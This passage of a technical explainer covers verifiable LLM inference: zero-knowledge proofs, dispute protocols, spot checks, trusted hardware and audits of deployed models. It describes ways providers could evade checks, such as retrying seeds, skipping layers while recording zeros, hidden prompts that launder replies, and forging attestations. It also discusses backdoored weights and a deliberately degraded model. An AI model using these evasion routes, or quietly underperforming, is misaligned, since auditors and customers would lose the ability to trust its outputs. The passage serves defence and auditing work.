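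A reply from a cheaper model would fail in the same way, so a customer who receives no proof cannot tell whether the provider cheated or honestly used ordinary arithmetic. Failures can also leak secrets because, as Song points out, whether a proof succeeds depends on values inside the model that the proof is supposed to hide. If some honest replies cannot be proved, a customer who sends enough requests can learn something about those values by seeing which proofs fail.

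### Random sampling and the choice of seed

Random sampling must also be exact. Sable derives each draw from a seed, and its integer model determines which token each possible draw selects.

The three tokens with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 in the earlier example have scores of 2, 1 and 0 at T = 1. Sable's integer model subtracts the highest score from each, takes the exponentials and rounds them to multiples of 1/4,096. In units of 1/4,096, the resulting weights are 4,096, 1,507 and 554, which add up to 6,157. The first token gets positions 0 to 4,095, the second gets 4,096 to 5,602, and the third gets the rest. If the seed yields the fraction 0.7, the position is 0.7 × 6,157, rounded down to 4,309, and the model must choose the second token. The proof only has to show that the weights are correct and that 4,309 lies between 4,096 and 5,602. Because of the rounding, a token less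 than about 1/8,000 as likely as the top choice gets a weight of zero, so the integer model can never produce it.

The proof would mean little if the provider could choose the seed by itself. To get the token with a 9 per cent chance, it would need to try about 11 seeds on average. It could reuse the same scores each time, since the seed changes only the draw. Selecting a whole reply takes more work but is still feasible. If one in 20 of M's replies to the clinic left out a warning about a drug interaction, a provider could generate about 20 replies, keep the one without the warning, and honestly prove that M had produced it.

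The customer's one-time number prevents this, because Sable's seed is a hash of that number, the commitment, the prompt and the decoding settings. The provider can still refuse a request when it dislikes the resulting seed and wait for the customer to try again, so Solberg suggests that customers count refusals.

If only the customer controls the seed and the model's weights are open, the customer could run the model privately, search for a seed that leads to an embarrassing reply, and then obtain a valid proof of that reply. The provider usually prevents this by publishing a hash of its own random number before it sees the customer's, and both numbers go into the seed. Song's FlashProve-Next takes a number from each side but does not stop the provider from trying many values for its own.

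Neither FlashProve nor Lim and Yong's prover covers sampling. Karvonen and colleagues check sampling without a cryptographic proof. Their method uses a sampling procedure common in serving software. The procedure adds a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. At temperature 1, with scores 2, 1 and 0 and random numbers 0.1, 1.3 and −0.4, the totals are 2.1, 2.3 and −0.4, so the token with score 1 is picked.

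An auditor who has the weights and the seed can repeat this calculation. If the provider returned the token with total 2.1, the auditor records a gap of 0.2. Rounding differences produce gaps only when two totals are nearly equal, and Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. A provider using a 4-bit copy of the model produces more and larger gaps, and 300 tokens were enough to distinguish such a provider almost perfectly from an honest one. Customers of a closed model cannot run this test because they don't have the weights.

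### What a provider can do about the mismatch

The cleanest solution is to serve the integer model, so that the proof covers the text the customer received. This loses accuracy and can also slow the service. Solberg compared an engine written for Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with an 8-bit floating-point version running in SGLang, a serving program, using one GPU, prompts of 4,096 tokens and replies of 512. For one request at a time, the integer model generated slightly more tokens per second (27.5 against 25.3). With 32 requests at once, it generated fewer (428.5 against 542). When prompt processing time was included, it delivered 58 per cent as many tokens per second, partly because Solberg's engine processes prompts in smaller groups.

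The integer model can also fail on an unusual input if a number leaves the range the circuit allows. Solberg found no such input in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences meant to provoke one, but a determined attacker could still find one. A provider that doesn't want to move every customer to the integer model has to run two services, and proofs from one can't be used to verify the other.

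A provider that keeps its floating-point service can ask the verifier to accept the looser criterion in FlashProve's optional policy. Someone has to choose the policy's limits, and, as Ticong notes, a passing result does not show how the provider generated the text. Another model, or a person, could have written a reply that is plausible under the integer model. Limits loose enough to admit honest floating-point replies would probably also admit replies from an 8-bit copy, which in Solberg's tests agreed with the 16-bit original more often than the integer model did.

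Song's approach also leaves the floating-point service unchanged, but it tests the arithmetic instead of the tokens. The provider records the values its engine computed and proves, for a sample of steps, that each result lies within the error that rounding could have caused. Each check starts from the recorded inputs to that step, so small differences do not accumulate across layers as they do when two versions of a model run separately. The bounds must be wide enough to accept results from honest hardware, so they also admit any shortcut whose effect is smaller than a rounding error.

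## Can disputes, spot checks or trusted hardware do the job for less?

Proving every step of a computation with FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary serving, and there are several ways to avoid it. Song's prover tests only a sample of the steps. In a dispute protocol, nobody proves anything unless two parties disagree, and then a referee re-runs one small step. Trusted hardware and activation fingerprints involve no proof. These methods usually take less computation, but most of them require the clinic to trust someone, or require a party other than the provider to hold M's weights.

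### Settling a dispute by re-running one step

The clinic could send its question to two companies that both hold M and accept the replies if they match. If they differ, the clinic has to find out which company is wrong without running all of M. In 2011, Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum proposed an efficient way to do this, called refereed delegation. Both companies start from the same weights and question, so if their replies differ, there must be a first step at which their computations differ. The referee, who can be the clinic, has to find that step and run it.

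Say the computation has 16 steps.

1. After every step, each company commits to its state, meaning the full contents of its memory, with the root of a Merkle tree.
2. The referee compares the two roots after step 8. They match, so the companies diverged later.
3. The roots after step 12 differ, so the companies diverged between steps 9 and 12.
4. The roots after step 10 match, and those after step 11 differ.
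5. The referee takes the state after step 10, on which both companies agree, and runs step 11. A company whose root does not match the result made a false claim.

Each comparison halves the disputed stretch, so a dispute over a trillion steps takes about 40 comparisons. The referee can check the last step without the whole memory, because one instruction touches only a few places, which the companies can open in the tree. A dishonest company gains nothing by lying about the midpoints, because wherever it moves from the true state to a false one, there is a step it cannot justify.

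The clinic gets the right reply if at least one of the companies is honest. If both cheat in different ways, the referee exposes one of them and accepts the other's wrong reply.

### Disputes on a blockchain

Truebit, which Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner described in 2017, moved the referee onto a blockchain. A program on Ethereum can do only a little computation, but a referee needs very little. Rollups that rely on disputes instead of proofs use the same idea.

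*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) applies this dispute-based approach to machine learning. A submitter runs the model, posts the result and puts down a deposit. Anyone may then re-run the model and challenge the result during a fixed period. If nobody does, the result stands. Normally nobody has to do more than run the model, so the hardware demands are modest. The team ran a version of LLaMA with 7 billion weights on a PC with 32 gigabytes of memory and no GPU.

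Disputes are harder because the simulated processor that the blockchain program can check has at most 4 gigabytes of memory and cannot use a GPU. Conway and colleagues therefore split a dispute into two phases. The parties first bisect over the network's operations, such as matrix products, which they can run on GPUs, to find the one in dispute. They then translate only that operation into processor instructions and bisect over those instructions. The simulated processor loads weights only when it needs them.

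The scheme also needs someone to check results. If submitters never cheat, checking wastes money, so nobody does it, and cheating becomes safe. This is known as the verifier's dilemma. Suppose a check costs a tenth of a cent and catching a cheat is worth a dollar to the checker, counting both the reward and the loss avoided. Checking then pays only if the submitter cheats more than once in a thousand results, so nobody will check a submitter who cheats less often. Truebit addressed this by planting deliberate errors and paying a jackpot to whoever found them.

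In opML, the submitter first publishes only a hash of the result combined with its own address. Each validator hashes the result with its own address, and if that hash falls below a threshold, the validator must respond or lose its deposit. A validator that has not run the model cannot tell whether it has to respond. In Conway and colleagues' example, a validator has to respond to one request in a thousand and loses a dollar if it doesn't. Skipping the check costs 0.1 cents per request on average, the same as running it, so a real system would need a slightly larger deposit. The mechanism adds 0.2 cents per request, twice the cost of the computation.

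### Why honest runs must agree to the last bit

Changing one bit of a state changes its Merkle root completely. The order of addition varies between GPUs, so two honest companies can get slightly different totals. The referee would find the step where this happened, run it with its own rounding, and wrongly conclude that at least one honest company had cheated. A dispute protocol therefore needs identical results, not just close ones. Conway and colleagues get them by using fixed-point arithmetic and software that imitates floating-point arithmetic in the same way on every machine.

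*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a system from the company Gensyn, keeps the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic but fixes the order of additions. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum, so a GPU can compute many entries at once without changing any of them. Within each entry, the software adds the terms one after another. It does the same for the other operations in the Llama models.

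This slows the GPU down. A Llama model with 1 billion weights took 58 per cent longer to run on an A100, and one with 8 billion weights took 98 per cent longer on an A100 with more memory. The smaller model took 218 per cent longer on the T4, a much weaker card. So far the software supports only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, while most services run large models in lower precision on several GPUs.

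Verde was built for disputes about training, but the same method works for replies. The two companies first find the pass through the model at which they diverged, and then the operation within it. They send the referee up to about a hundred hashes at once, which takes fewer rounds than halving the stretch each time. The referee has to compute an operation only if the companies agree on the operation and its inputs but not on its output. The largest operation in a typical language model can be split into pieces that need a few dozen megabytes of memory, so the clinic could referee on a laptop.

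Two companies that each run 1.6 to 2 times slower than normal together do three to four times the work of one ordinary run, far below FlashProve's overhead. The ordinary run uses 32-bit arithmetic, so the overhead is larger compared with a service that uses 8 or 16 bits.

The main obstacle is that two independent companies must hold the model M. This is easy for an open model, but only the maker of a closed model has its weights, and a second copy run by the same maker is not independent. Arun and colleagues add that even separate companies could fail together if they rent the same data centre.

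### Checking a random sample

A spot check needs only one company. The provider commits to the trace, the record of every intermediate value, and the verifier then picks random parts of it to inspect. If a fraction σ of the parts is wrong, one random check misses the error with probability 1 − σ, and k independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. The chance of detection is therefore

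1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

For a 99 per cent chance of detection, the verifier needs 7 checks if half of the trace is wrong, 44 if a tenth is wrong, and 459 if one part in a hundred is wrong. These numbers don't depend on the length of the trace.

Spot checks work well against a provider that wants to save money, because it has to skip a lot of work to save much. They work badly against an intruder who alters a single step, because checks on the raw trace do not amplify a single false value as sumcheck does. A full proof would catch that intruder.

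Lim and Yong built their prover around this trade-off. It divides a run of Llama 2 70B into 163 chunks and commits to the values at every boundary. It then proves the first and last chunks, which tie the proof to the question and the reply, and three drawn at random from the other 161. Proving these five chunks took 21 minutes. Checking the 4.34 MiB proof took 46 seconds and did not require the weights, though the prover does not hide them. If one of the 161 chunks is bad, the random sample has a 1.9 per cent chance of including it. If a provider cheated in one of those chunks every time, it would take 37 audits to have an even chance of catching it and 160 to have a 95 per cent chance.

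Who picks the sample also matters. If the provider derives the sample with the Fiat–Shamir transform, it can retry offline until the sample misses the bad chunks. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2, so even if each sample had a 99% chance of catching the provider, finding one that missed the bad chunks would take little more than a second on average. The verifier should send a random number after receiving the commitment, and accept only one commitment per request.

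### Opening values instead of proving them

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, by Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, replaces the proof with random checks. The verifier picks a random value in the output layer, and the provider reveals that value, the values that feed it and the weights that connect them, with Merkle paths. The verifier recomputes the output value, then picks one of the values that feed it at random and repeats the check, continuing back to the question. The team first considered checking random neurons anywhere in the network, but related models compute nearly the same values in their early layers, so those checks could miss a substituted model.

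With Llama 2 7B on a consumer GPU, the provider committed to the trace in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove the same model on that machine. Checking took 12.44 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM, and the data came to about 3.4 megabytes. But zkLLM covers every step and keeps the weights secret. Each of these checks reveals some weights, so the method suits open models.

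The evidence that it catches cheats is experimental. The researchers compared the chat version of Llama 2 7B with the base version, whose weights differ by about 5 per cent, and found measurable differences in all 32 blocks of layers, with the largest in the last block. They also tried to forge values to fit the genuine weights, but none of 3.5 million paths came close.

These experiments mostly cover providers that run a different model. A provider could also run M honestly and then raise the score of one token. Checking a single path would detect this only if the path started at that token, one of 32,000 in Llama 2's vocabulary. The researchers acknowledge that their test would rarely detect cleverer tampering with a language model's output and leave that problem open.

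### Sampling ordinary serving

Song's FlashProve-Next, published in November 2026, is also meant to work for closed models, because it proves the sampled steps in zero knowledge instead of revealing their values. A step counts as correct if its recorded result lies within the rounding bounds described earlier.

By default, the guarantee covers providers that get at least half of the computation wrong, or choose at least half of the tokens against the sampling rule. The prover draws 105 checks from each of three pools: the work on the input, the work on the reply, and the choice of tokens. If half of a pool is bad, the probability that all 105 checks miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song allows for a provider that retries 2⁶⁴ times offline, which raises its chance of escaping detection to about 2⁻⁴¹. The separate pools matter because, with a 10,000-token question and a 500-token reply, the reply accounts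 for about 5 per cent of the computation. With one pool, a provider could use a cheap model for the whole reply and stay far below the 50 per cent threshold.

Song warns that a provider could skip just under half of the work on every reply and still be accepted. That seems too pessimistic if the provider gets only one attempt, since even a provider that skips a tenth of the work would pass 105 checks only about once in 64,000 attempts. But a provider could feasibly make 64,000 attempts offline, so the checks don't reliably catch small amounts of skipped work unless the verifier supplies the random seed. Lowering the threshold for skipped work to a tenth would take 2,073 checks instead of 315 and make proving about 6.6 times slower.

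Song chose one half because common shortcuts affect most of the computation. When a different small model replaced the 600-million-weight Qwen3-0.6B, operations accounting for 82 per cent of the compute fell outside the bounds. With 4-bit weights, the figure was 68 per cent.

In one experiment, a provider exploited a loophole by skipping every other layer and recording zeros as the inputs to the missing steps. Zero times any weight is zero, so those steps passed, and only about 0.01 per cent of the computation counted as bad although the provider had saved 38 per cent. Song now also counts a step as bad if the steps that produced its inputs are bad, going back three levels. Song estimates that a provider could still blank out most of the layers' work on the question with only about 4 per cent of the computation counted as bad, but treats this as an exotic attack outside the system's scope.

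The sampling has not yet made proofs faster. The full set of 315 checks on Qwen3-0.6B took 3,878 seconds, about a thousand times the 3.84 seconds the model took to generate the reply. A newer version, with a seed from the verifier and 153 checks, took 570 seconds, or 103 times as long as generating the reply. FlashProve's lower figure is measured against a server that handles many requests at once, which is a much harder baseline. Recording the engine's values also slowed a 4-billion-weight model by 1 to 13 per cent.

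Much of the system is unfinished. The largest model with a proof of a full reply has 4 billion weights, and that run used six checks. The argument that the newer version hides the weights is incomplete, and Song's fast verification program cannot yet check proofs of full replies.

### Proving some replies in full

Song suggests proving only one reply in a hundred to keep the extra computation below that of serving. Full proofs could be sampled in the same way, as Kang and colleagues proposed for image classifiers. If the clinic kept all its replies and asked for proofs of a random 1 per cent, FlashProve's overhead would fall to less than one extra run per reply on average. The provider could not change a reply after learning that the clinic had picked it, but it would have to serve the integer model to every customer who might ask for a proof.

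The detection formula applies here too. A provider that used a cheaper model for half of its replies would probably be caught within 7 proofs, or 700 replies. If it did so for one reply in a hundred, the clinic would need 459 proofs for a 99 per cent chance of detection, and collecting them would take well over a year at 100 questions a day.

### Trusted hardware

With trusted hardware, a signature replaces the proof. As a server starts, a security chip hashes each piece of software and signs the final hash. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design in which a separate key server compares this signed report, called an attestation, with the hash of reviewed code. The key server releases the keys that decrypt the weights and the customer's text only if the hashes match. A customer can receive an attestation without learning the weights, and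 it covers the serving software as it runs, in floating point and with random sampling.

Trusted hardware also slows computation only a little. Song reports that Cai and colleagues found an H100 in protected mode lost 2.9 per cent of its throughput when serving 64 requests at once and 15.4 per cent when serving one.

In return, the clinic has to trust the chip maker's signing keys and firmware, and the people who can touch the machine. The last is awkward because the provider or its data centre holds the machine. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that ways to share encrypted memory with an AI chip were not yet well established, and that it would rely on its data-centre operators for physical security. That October, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and recovered keys that sign attestations. Someone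 with such a key can forge a report for software that never ran in protected mode.

### Activation fingerprints

An activation fingerprint is a compressed record of the values inside a model as it writes a reply. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the values themselves. The verifier runs its own copy of the model once over the finished text, which is faster than generating it, and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. In the team's tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or precision with no false alarms, even when the two sides used different types of GPU.

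A verifier who reruns the model needs both its weights and the hardware to run them. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes the need for the hardware. The customer hides three test tokens at random places in an encrypted prompt and compares the model's scores for them with a list that a trusted party computed once. On the paper's distance measure, honest runs differed by at most 10.9, while the smallest dishonest change, one step of fine-tuning, produced a difference of 471. The provider has to compute on text it cannot read, which is much slower than ordinary serving, and the weights must be public.

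The clinic's M is closed, which leaves it with trusted hardware or zero-knowledge proofs unless the maker gives the weights to an independent party.

| Method | Whom the clinic must trust | Works with closed weights? | Cost | What a failed check proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute protocol | At least one of the companies that ran M | Only if a second company holds them | 3 to 4 ordinary runs | A particular company computed a particular step wrongly |
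| Spot check with opened values | The provider not to tamper in subtle ways | No | Milliseconds | The provider's record does not fit M's weights |
| Spot check with zero-knowledge proofs | The provider not to make small changes | Yes, by design | About 100 times the time to generate a reply, on a small model | The provider could not show that the sampled steps were right |
| Trusted hardware | The chip maker and whoever guards the machine | Yes | 3 to 15 per cent of throughput | The server did not show that it runs the approved software |
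| Activation fingerprint | A verifier who holds M | Only if the maker shares them with the verifier | One pass through M | The model, prompt or precision differs from what the provider claimed |
| Full proof with FlashProve | Nobody, apart from the proof system and its software | Yes | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of serving | The provider has no valid proof for this reply |

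## What can an auditor conclude from a valid proof?

Suppose the clinic has a reply from M with a full proof, and the proof passes the check. Unless the proof system or its software is faulty, the clinic knows that the statement it proves is true. That statement is narrower than "M wrote this", and much of an auditor's work is finding out what each part of it refers to.

### The parts of the statement

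*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes the statement that provers for closed models usually use, which contains the architecture, the prompt, the output and the commitment. If the provider samples at random, the statement also needs a sampling rule.

| Part | What it fixes | What the clinic has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The layers, their sizes and the rounding rules | Whether this is the design that someone tested |
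| Commitment | One exact set of weights | Who vouches that these are M's weights |
| Prompt | Every token the model read | Whether it contains anything besides the clinic's question |
| Output | The tokens that the proof covers | Whether they are the whole reply |
| Sampling rule | How scores turn into tokens | How much freedom it leaves the provider |

The architecture must be included because weights alone do not determine a reply. A provider could leave out half of M's layers and still use only M's weights, but the replies would not be M's. Developers build the architecture into the verifier's software, so a clinic that downloads the provider's verifier without checking it is also trusting the provider about the architecture.

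A valid proof ties the reply to whatever weights the provider committed to, but the statement it proves does not include the name M. Gong and colleagues describe this guarantee as relative to the commitment, so somebody must establish separately that the committed weights are M.

### One audit from test to production

Suppose an independent evaluator, perhaps a medical association, tests M in March, and the clinic wants to rely on the results in September. The audit could go as follows.

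1. The provider commits to M's weights and gives the evaluator the commitment, K.
2. The evaluator sends its test questions. The provider returns the replies, with proofs against K for those the evaluator picks.
3. The evaluator scores the replies and publishes the scores together with K, the architecture, the sampling rule and any hidden prompt that was in place.
4. The clinic copies K from the evaluator's publication.
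5. In September the clinic picks some replies it has already received, asks the provider for proofs, and checks them against K.

The evaluator needs proofs during the test too. Help Net Security notes that an evaluator, like a customer, has no way to confirm that the model it tested is the one in service. A provider could let the evaluator test an excellent model and commit to a cheaper one. Every proof in September would then be valid, even though the published scores came from a model that no customer used. The evaluator can close this gap by requesting proofs for a small random sample of the test replies. If it picks 44 replies after receiving all of them, it has a 99 per cent chance of exposing a provider that used another model for a tenth of the test. At about 0.65 cents for a full FlashProve window, those proofs would cost less than 30 cents.

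The provider has to serve the integer version of M from the test onwards, because its proofs cover only that version. The September checks should cover replies that ordinary customers received, because a provider that recognises the evaluator's account could reserve the tested model for that account. Checking a proof requires seeing the question and the reply, and the clinic's questions contain patient data. The clinic can avoid sharing them by running the verifier itself and telling the evaluator only whether the proofs passed.

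The clinic also needs a rule for missing proofs. A provider may have an innocent reason for not sending one, such as a conversation longer than 1,024 tokens or a server crash. But if the contract forgives missing proofs for one reply in a hundred, a dishonest provider can cheat on that many replies and claim their proofs were lost.

If all of this holds, the clinic can conclude that the model tested in March gives the reply it received in September. However, Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) points out that the provider generates the proof after the reply, so a customer may read an altered reply before anyone detects the change. With FlashProve's full batches, the delay is about four minutes, including the check. A clinic could hold back a reply about a dangerous drug for that long, but probably would not for routine questions.

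### Where the commitment comes from

A customer who accepts the model commitment from the service under test learns very little from a valid proof, because the service could commit to any model and supply valid proofs for every reply. Ticong therefore advises customers to obtain the commitment from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity.

Which party the clinic can rely on depends on whom it suspects. If it buys M through a router it doesn't trust, the commitment on the maker's own website is enough, because the maker has no reason to help a reseller pass off a cheaper model as M. If it suspects the maker, it needs an evaluator who saw valid proofs during the test. For an open model, anyone can compute a commitment like Sable's from the published weights, so the clinic doesn't have to trust either party.

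A provider could also give one commitment to the evaluator and another to the clinic. The clinic would notice only if it compared its commitment with the evaluator's, which is a reason to keep one public list where every customer and evaluator looks up the same entry.

Commitments also go out of date. Changing a single weight changes the commitment completely, so the clinic cannot tell a minor correction from a different model. Either way, the March scores no longer apply to the model it is using. Even if the weights stay the same, FlashProve's random padding runs out after about 16 million requests. At a million proved replies a day, the provider would need a new commitment roughly every 16 days. Because the new commitment hides the weights, it looks unrelated to the old one. The provider must then prove that both contain the same weights, or the evaluator must connect the new commitment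 to the tested model some other way, such as by repeating part of the test.

### What stays outside the statement

A hosted service includes more than a model. A classifier, usually a much smaller model, may first decide whether to allow the customer's request. The serving software adds a hidden prompt, M runs, and a filter may block or rewrite the reply. The statement being proved usually covers only M's run.

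The clinic will notice if a filter rewrites M's reply, just as it would notice a router's changes. But if the classifier blocks a question and the service sends a stock refusal, M never runs, so there is no computation by M to prove. The clinic then can't tell whether the provider applied its published rule or a stricter one. The provider could also commit to the classifier and prove its decision, which would take little extra computation if the classifier is small.

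Hidden prompts are harder to handle because a provider may regard them as trade secrets. M read the hidden prompt along with the clinic's question, so both belong in the statement. The provider could keep the prompt's text in the witness and publish a hash of it. The clinic would then know that the same hidden prompt came before each of its questions, and an evaluator who had read the prompt could tell the clinic what was in it. A statement that allowed any hidden text would be close to worthless, because the provider could have a cheaper model write the reply, instruct M in the hidden prompt to repeat it word for word, and obtain a valid proof.

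If M looks up a drug in an outside database, the proof must also cover where the entry came from, as zkAgent's proofs do. If a proof covers only selected tokens, Ticong advises customers to make sure these include the text they plan to rely on, which for the clinic is the dosage.

A valid proof does not show that a reply is true or safe. If M recommends the wrong dose, the proof of that reply is still valid. Proofs are also valid if the weights already contained a backdoor when the provider committed to them. If an intruder installed the backdoor afterwards, the altered weights would no longer match K and the proofs would fail.

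Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) describes how customers could use proofs to convince someone else. A software developer could show that an advanced security model had reviewed its code, and a company could show that a particular model had approved its business plan. But the customer chooses the prompt and can ask as often as it likes. A developer whose code fails nine reviews and passes the tenth can present only the tenth, with a valid proof. Anyone relying on the review should read the prompt, and preferably write it.

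### Would a proof have exposed Claude Fable's degraded answers?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic published a system card describing Claude Fable's tests and safeguards. The terms of service prohibited using Fable to develop frontier language models. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, Anthropic wrote in the card that a classifier would look for such use. If it found any, Anthropic would silently make Fable's answers worse by modifying the prompt, applying steering vectors or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

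Forethought, a research group, argues that this plausibly went against Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants its models to behave. It says Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is holding back. After a public outcry, Anthropic changed the policy so that requests that trigger the classifier now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user can see when this happens.

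If Anthropic had served an integer version of Fable and accompanied every reply with a proof against the same public commitment, each of the three methods would have left a trace.

- An instruction added to the prompt would have appeared in the statement, where the customer could read it. If Anthropic had listed only the customer's own words, the proof would almost certainly have failed, because Fable would have answered differently without the instruction.
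- A steering vector is a list of numbers that the serving software adds to the values passing between two layers, to push the model towards some behaviour. The addition is not part of the declared architecture, so the recorded values would not have followed from one another as the circuit requires.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adds a small set of trained weights alongside the original ones. Those weights would not have been in the commitment.

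Customers would then have found that proofs passed for most subjects but failed or never arrived for questions about building language models. A single failure would have meant little, but that pattern would have been hard to explain away. They could not have learned from it which method Anthropic was using, or why.

Conditions were very different in June 2026, since Anthropic did not release FlashProve until November. Its window of 1,024 tokens is also too short for most programming work. The strict check would have revealed no pattern in a service that ran in floating point, because honest replies would have failed it too. Mild steering might have passed under FlashProve's looser policy.

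Anthropic could also have trained Fable itself to give poor answers on this subject. Every proof would still have been valid, because the answers would have come from the committed weights. Only tests of the model's behaviour that included the sensitive questions could reveal that kind of degradation.

The public learned of the policy because Anthropic disclosed it. Forethought worries more about undisclosed changes, such as making a model less honest on a sensitive question or making it favour one government. Such a change might apply only to one political party's supporters or to a single person, and random checks across all customers would rarely find it. If a change affected one reply in 10,000, auditors would need proofs of about 46,000 randomly chosen replies for a 99 per cent chance of including an affected one. Someone who suspected they were the target would have a much better chance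 of finding the change by asking for proofs of their own replies.

For the near term, Forethought asks companies to pledge not to use hidden interventions and to publish "system specs", which would describe the behavior of the whole service, not just the model. It expects third-party verification to replace such pledges eventually. A system spec would help an auditor either way, because it would list the classifiers, hidden prompts and fallback models that a statement about M leaves out.

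### Proving a test score

In the clinic's audit, the evaluator had to send its own questions and mark the replies. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (South et al., 2024) proposes a method for the provider to prove the score directly instead. The provider compiles the model into one key for making proofs and another for checking them. It then proves the model's output on every item in a test set and combines the proofs into a single attestation of the score. Anyone with the checking key can later confirm that a new reply comes from weights with the same hash as those that earned the score. The attestation has to cover the complete test set, or the provider could leave out the questions the model got wrong.

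South and colleagues built this with EZKL and tested it on models that were not neural networks, several kinds of small network, and small transformers. FlashProve's published speeds allow a rough estimate of the cost for a large model. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and each answer is a single letter, so proving one token per question is enough. If every question filled the window, one H100 would need about 36 hours, which would cost about $90 at $2.49 an hour, a small amount when spread over every customer who reads the score. The proofs would take up about 260 gigabytes before being combined, and checking them all would take about 80 hours on a single processor thread.

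The weakness of this approach is that MMLU's questions are public, so a provider could train M on the answers, commit to the trained model, and prove an excellent score.

*zkLLMPoT* describes a protocol that prevents the trainer from adapting the weights to the test. The auditor first decides what to measure and which range of results is acceptable, but reveals the test sequences only after the trainer has committed to the weights. The trainer then runs the model on the sequences, announces the result, and proves it. Each set of sequences works only once, because a trainer that has seen them can use them to train the next version.

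By default, the result is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the text. If the model gave the three correct next tokens in a short sequence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is

−ln 0.5 − ln 0.25 − ln 0.8 = 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 = 2.30

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. The auditor can choose another measure without changing the rest of the proof. The loss on a set of refusals to dangerous requests measures how readily the model would refuse them. The difference in loss between texts about two groups of people is a simple measure of fairness. An unusually low loss on one particular document suggests that the model memorised it in training.

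With 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. The times cover the main operations of a transformer, measured separately, so a complete proof would take somewhat longer.

### Fairness and training data

An average over two groups gives no assurance to an individual whose loan application a model has rejected. FairProof (Chhavi Yadav, Amrita Roy Chowdhury, Dan Boneh and Kamalika Chaudhuri, 2024) gives each applicant a certificate along with the decision. The certificate contains a distance, and anyone whose data lie within that distance of the applicant's gets the same decision, regardless of protected group.

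Suppose a lender's model computes 3a + 4b − 10 from an applicant's income a and savings b, subtracts 5 for members of one group, and approves the loan if the result is positive. An applicant with a = 2 and b = 3 scores 8, or 3 as a member of that group. Dividing the score by √(3² + 4²) = 5 gives the distance at which the decision would change, 1.6 or 0.6. The certificate has to hold for both groups, so it contains the smaller distance, 0.6. If the applicant's group had changed the decision, the distance would have been 0.

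A ReLU network consists of many such linear formulas, each valid in its own region of inputs. The prover therefore also has to show that no neighbouring region contains a closer point where the decision changes. This is slow even for small networks. Yadav and colleagues reported proving times of about a minute per certificate for networks with a tiny fraction of a language model's weights.

Questions about training data require proving a different statement. A low loss on a copyrighted novel suggests that M trained on it, but the novel may be easy to predict, or M's training data may have included long quotations from it. In ZkAudit (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024), the provider commits to its training data as well as its weights, and proves once that training on this data produced these weights. An auditor can then request a computation, such as a check for training images that closely resemble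 a given photograph. The provider runs the computation privately and returns the answer with a proof. The auditor sees the model's architecture but not its weights.

The answers are only worth having with the proof of training, because without it a provider could commit to a clean collection of texts that M had never seen. This proof also takes the most computation, since the prover has to go through every step of training. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues demonstrated their scheme on image classifiers and simple recommenders. *zkLLMPoT* cites a later system, Kaizen, that needs about 15 minutes for each training step of VGG-11, an image network of modest size, so a thousand steps would take more than ten days. A language model has far more weights and trains for many more steps, so for now a provider can prove what M does on an auditor's text but not what M was trained on.

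### Who wants these proofs

On 17 May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held the AViD workshop on assurance and verification of AI development, which drew more than 100 researchers and engineers. The organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026*, reports considerable interest in proving which version of a model is running, because this seemed both feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo often see little of a developer's internal work, and a proof would let them check whether the deployed model is still the one they tested. Developers could also use such a proof to detect tampering with a deployed model by an employee or intruder.

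Evaluators also have secrets to protect, since a test for dangerous biological knowledge may contain questions that nobody should publish. Koen van der Veen of OpenMined described ways to run an audit without the developer handing over its model or the auditor handing over its questions. The provers for language models don't hide the questions from the provider, which has to read a question to answer it.

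By the time of the workshop, Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype of provable inference. It released FlashProve in November and announced it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Roy Rinberg, who spoke at the workshop about checking replies by recomputing them, is the article's first author, and Alessandro Chiesa, one of the designers of Zerocash, is a co-author.

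According to Razzaq, Anthropic suggests that regulators could also use proofs to enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models. A regulator would keep a list of approved commitments and check proofs of sampled replies against it. This would cover only the sampled replies, so a company could still run an unapproved model for its own staff or for customers whose replies are never sampled.

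Anthropic's idea for rules on the pace of AI development is that proofs would confirm that a company's hardware is answering customers and not training a new model. But as Gong and colleagues point out, a valid proof shows that a reply is consistent with the committed weights, not how much computation the provider spent on it. To check how a data centre spends its time, a regulator would need other measurements, such as the power readings that several AViD participants are studying. Research groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are trying to extend zero-knowledge proofs to cover the amount of computation used in training.

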